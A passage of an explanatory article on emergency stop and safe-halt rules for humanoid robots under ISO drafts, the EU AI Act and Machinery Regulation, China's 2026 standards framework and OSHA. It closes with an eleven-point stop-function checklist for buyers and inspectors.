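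The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid that someone steers through a headset could therefore be excluded, even though it would fall just as hard if it lost power. The draft also doesn't cover homes. ISO is revising the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, which covers non-industrial service robots.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The current wording of Article 14 of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state".

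Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no stopping time or failure rate, and it protects people mainly through those assigned to oversee the system. Someone in a warehouse aisle who doesn't have that role depends on machinery rules to require a stop button within reach.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The regulation also moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements that reflect them to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

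EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, explains that a maker should in principle need only one conformity assessment instead of two, but warns that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until the Commission does so, the Machinery Regulation's own requirements on stopping still apply from January 2027, so a robot maker has no reason to wait.

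Whether the AI in a robot counts as a safety component depends partly on the maker's stated purpose. The amended Act includes AI meant to prevent risks to people and excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency. But AI whose failure would endanger people counts whatever its purpose. A maker would have a weak case for calling a stop-word detector a convenience if people had come to depend on it for their safety.

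### China and the United States

China released a framework of standards for humanoid robots on 28 February 2026. It has six parts, including one on safety and ethics, according to *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The committee behind the framework also published an initial list of 52 standards.

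Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that the framework requires emergency stop mechanisms and limits on force. A robot that loses its connection or meets an unfamiliar situation must default to a safe state, for example by freezing or slowly lowering its arms. Freezing would suit a humanoid with both feet on the floor, but one that froze mid-step would fall over.

The framework seems closer to a plan than to a set of tests. SESEC lists 14 related standards, none of which had been published. Most were still drafts or at an earlier stage, and one had been dropped. The standards may matter soon. *Nation sets standards to propel humanoid robot industry toward mass production* (Ma, 2026) reports that officials at the committee's July 2026 meeting described the industry as moving towards large-scale commercial use.

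In the United States, OSHA's technical manual has a chapter on industrial robot systems. Employers also have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, which could include a humanoid that cannot stop safely.

### A checklist for buyers and inspectors

A buyer or inspector can complete this list in about a day, with the maker's help for the electrical checks. A failure on any of the first five points is a good reason to keep the robot out of service until the maker fixes the problem.

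1. Press the emergency stop while the robot is moving at full speed with its heaviest load. It should stop within the distance the maker states, without falling or dropping anything.
2. Switch off the remote while the robot is moving. The robot should stop within the stated timeout and stay still when the remote comes back on.
3. Disconnect one of the button's two circuits. The robot should stop and not restart until someone reconnects it.
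4. Release the button. Nothing should move until someone gives a separate start command.
5. Ask whether any software that drives the robot can delay, change or release a stop. The answer should be no, and the maker should be able to demonstrate it.
6. Ask for the approved exit state at each stage of the task, and who approved it.
7. Ask how many stop trials the maker ran in total, how many failed, and whether the settings were the same as those on the delivered robot.
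8. Ask for the PL or SIL of the whole stop function, including the brakes or balancing software. A certificate for the button alone is not enough.
9. Check which standards the maker claims to meet, which editions, and whether they cover both the arm and the base.
10. Read the stop log for unexplained stops and for presses at the end of shifts.
11. Ask the people who work beside the robot how they switch it off, and what they do when it stops for no reason.
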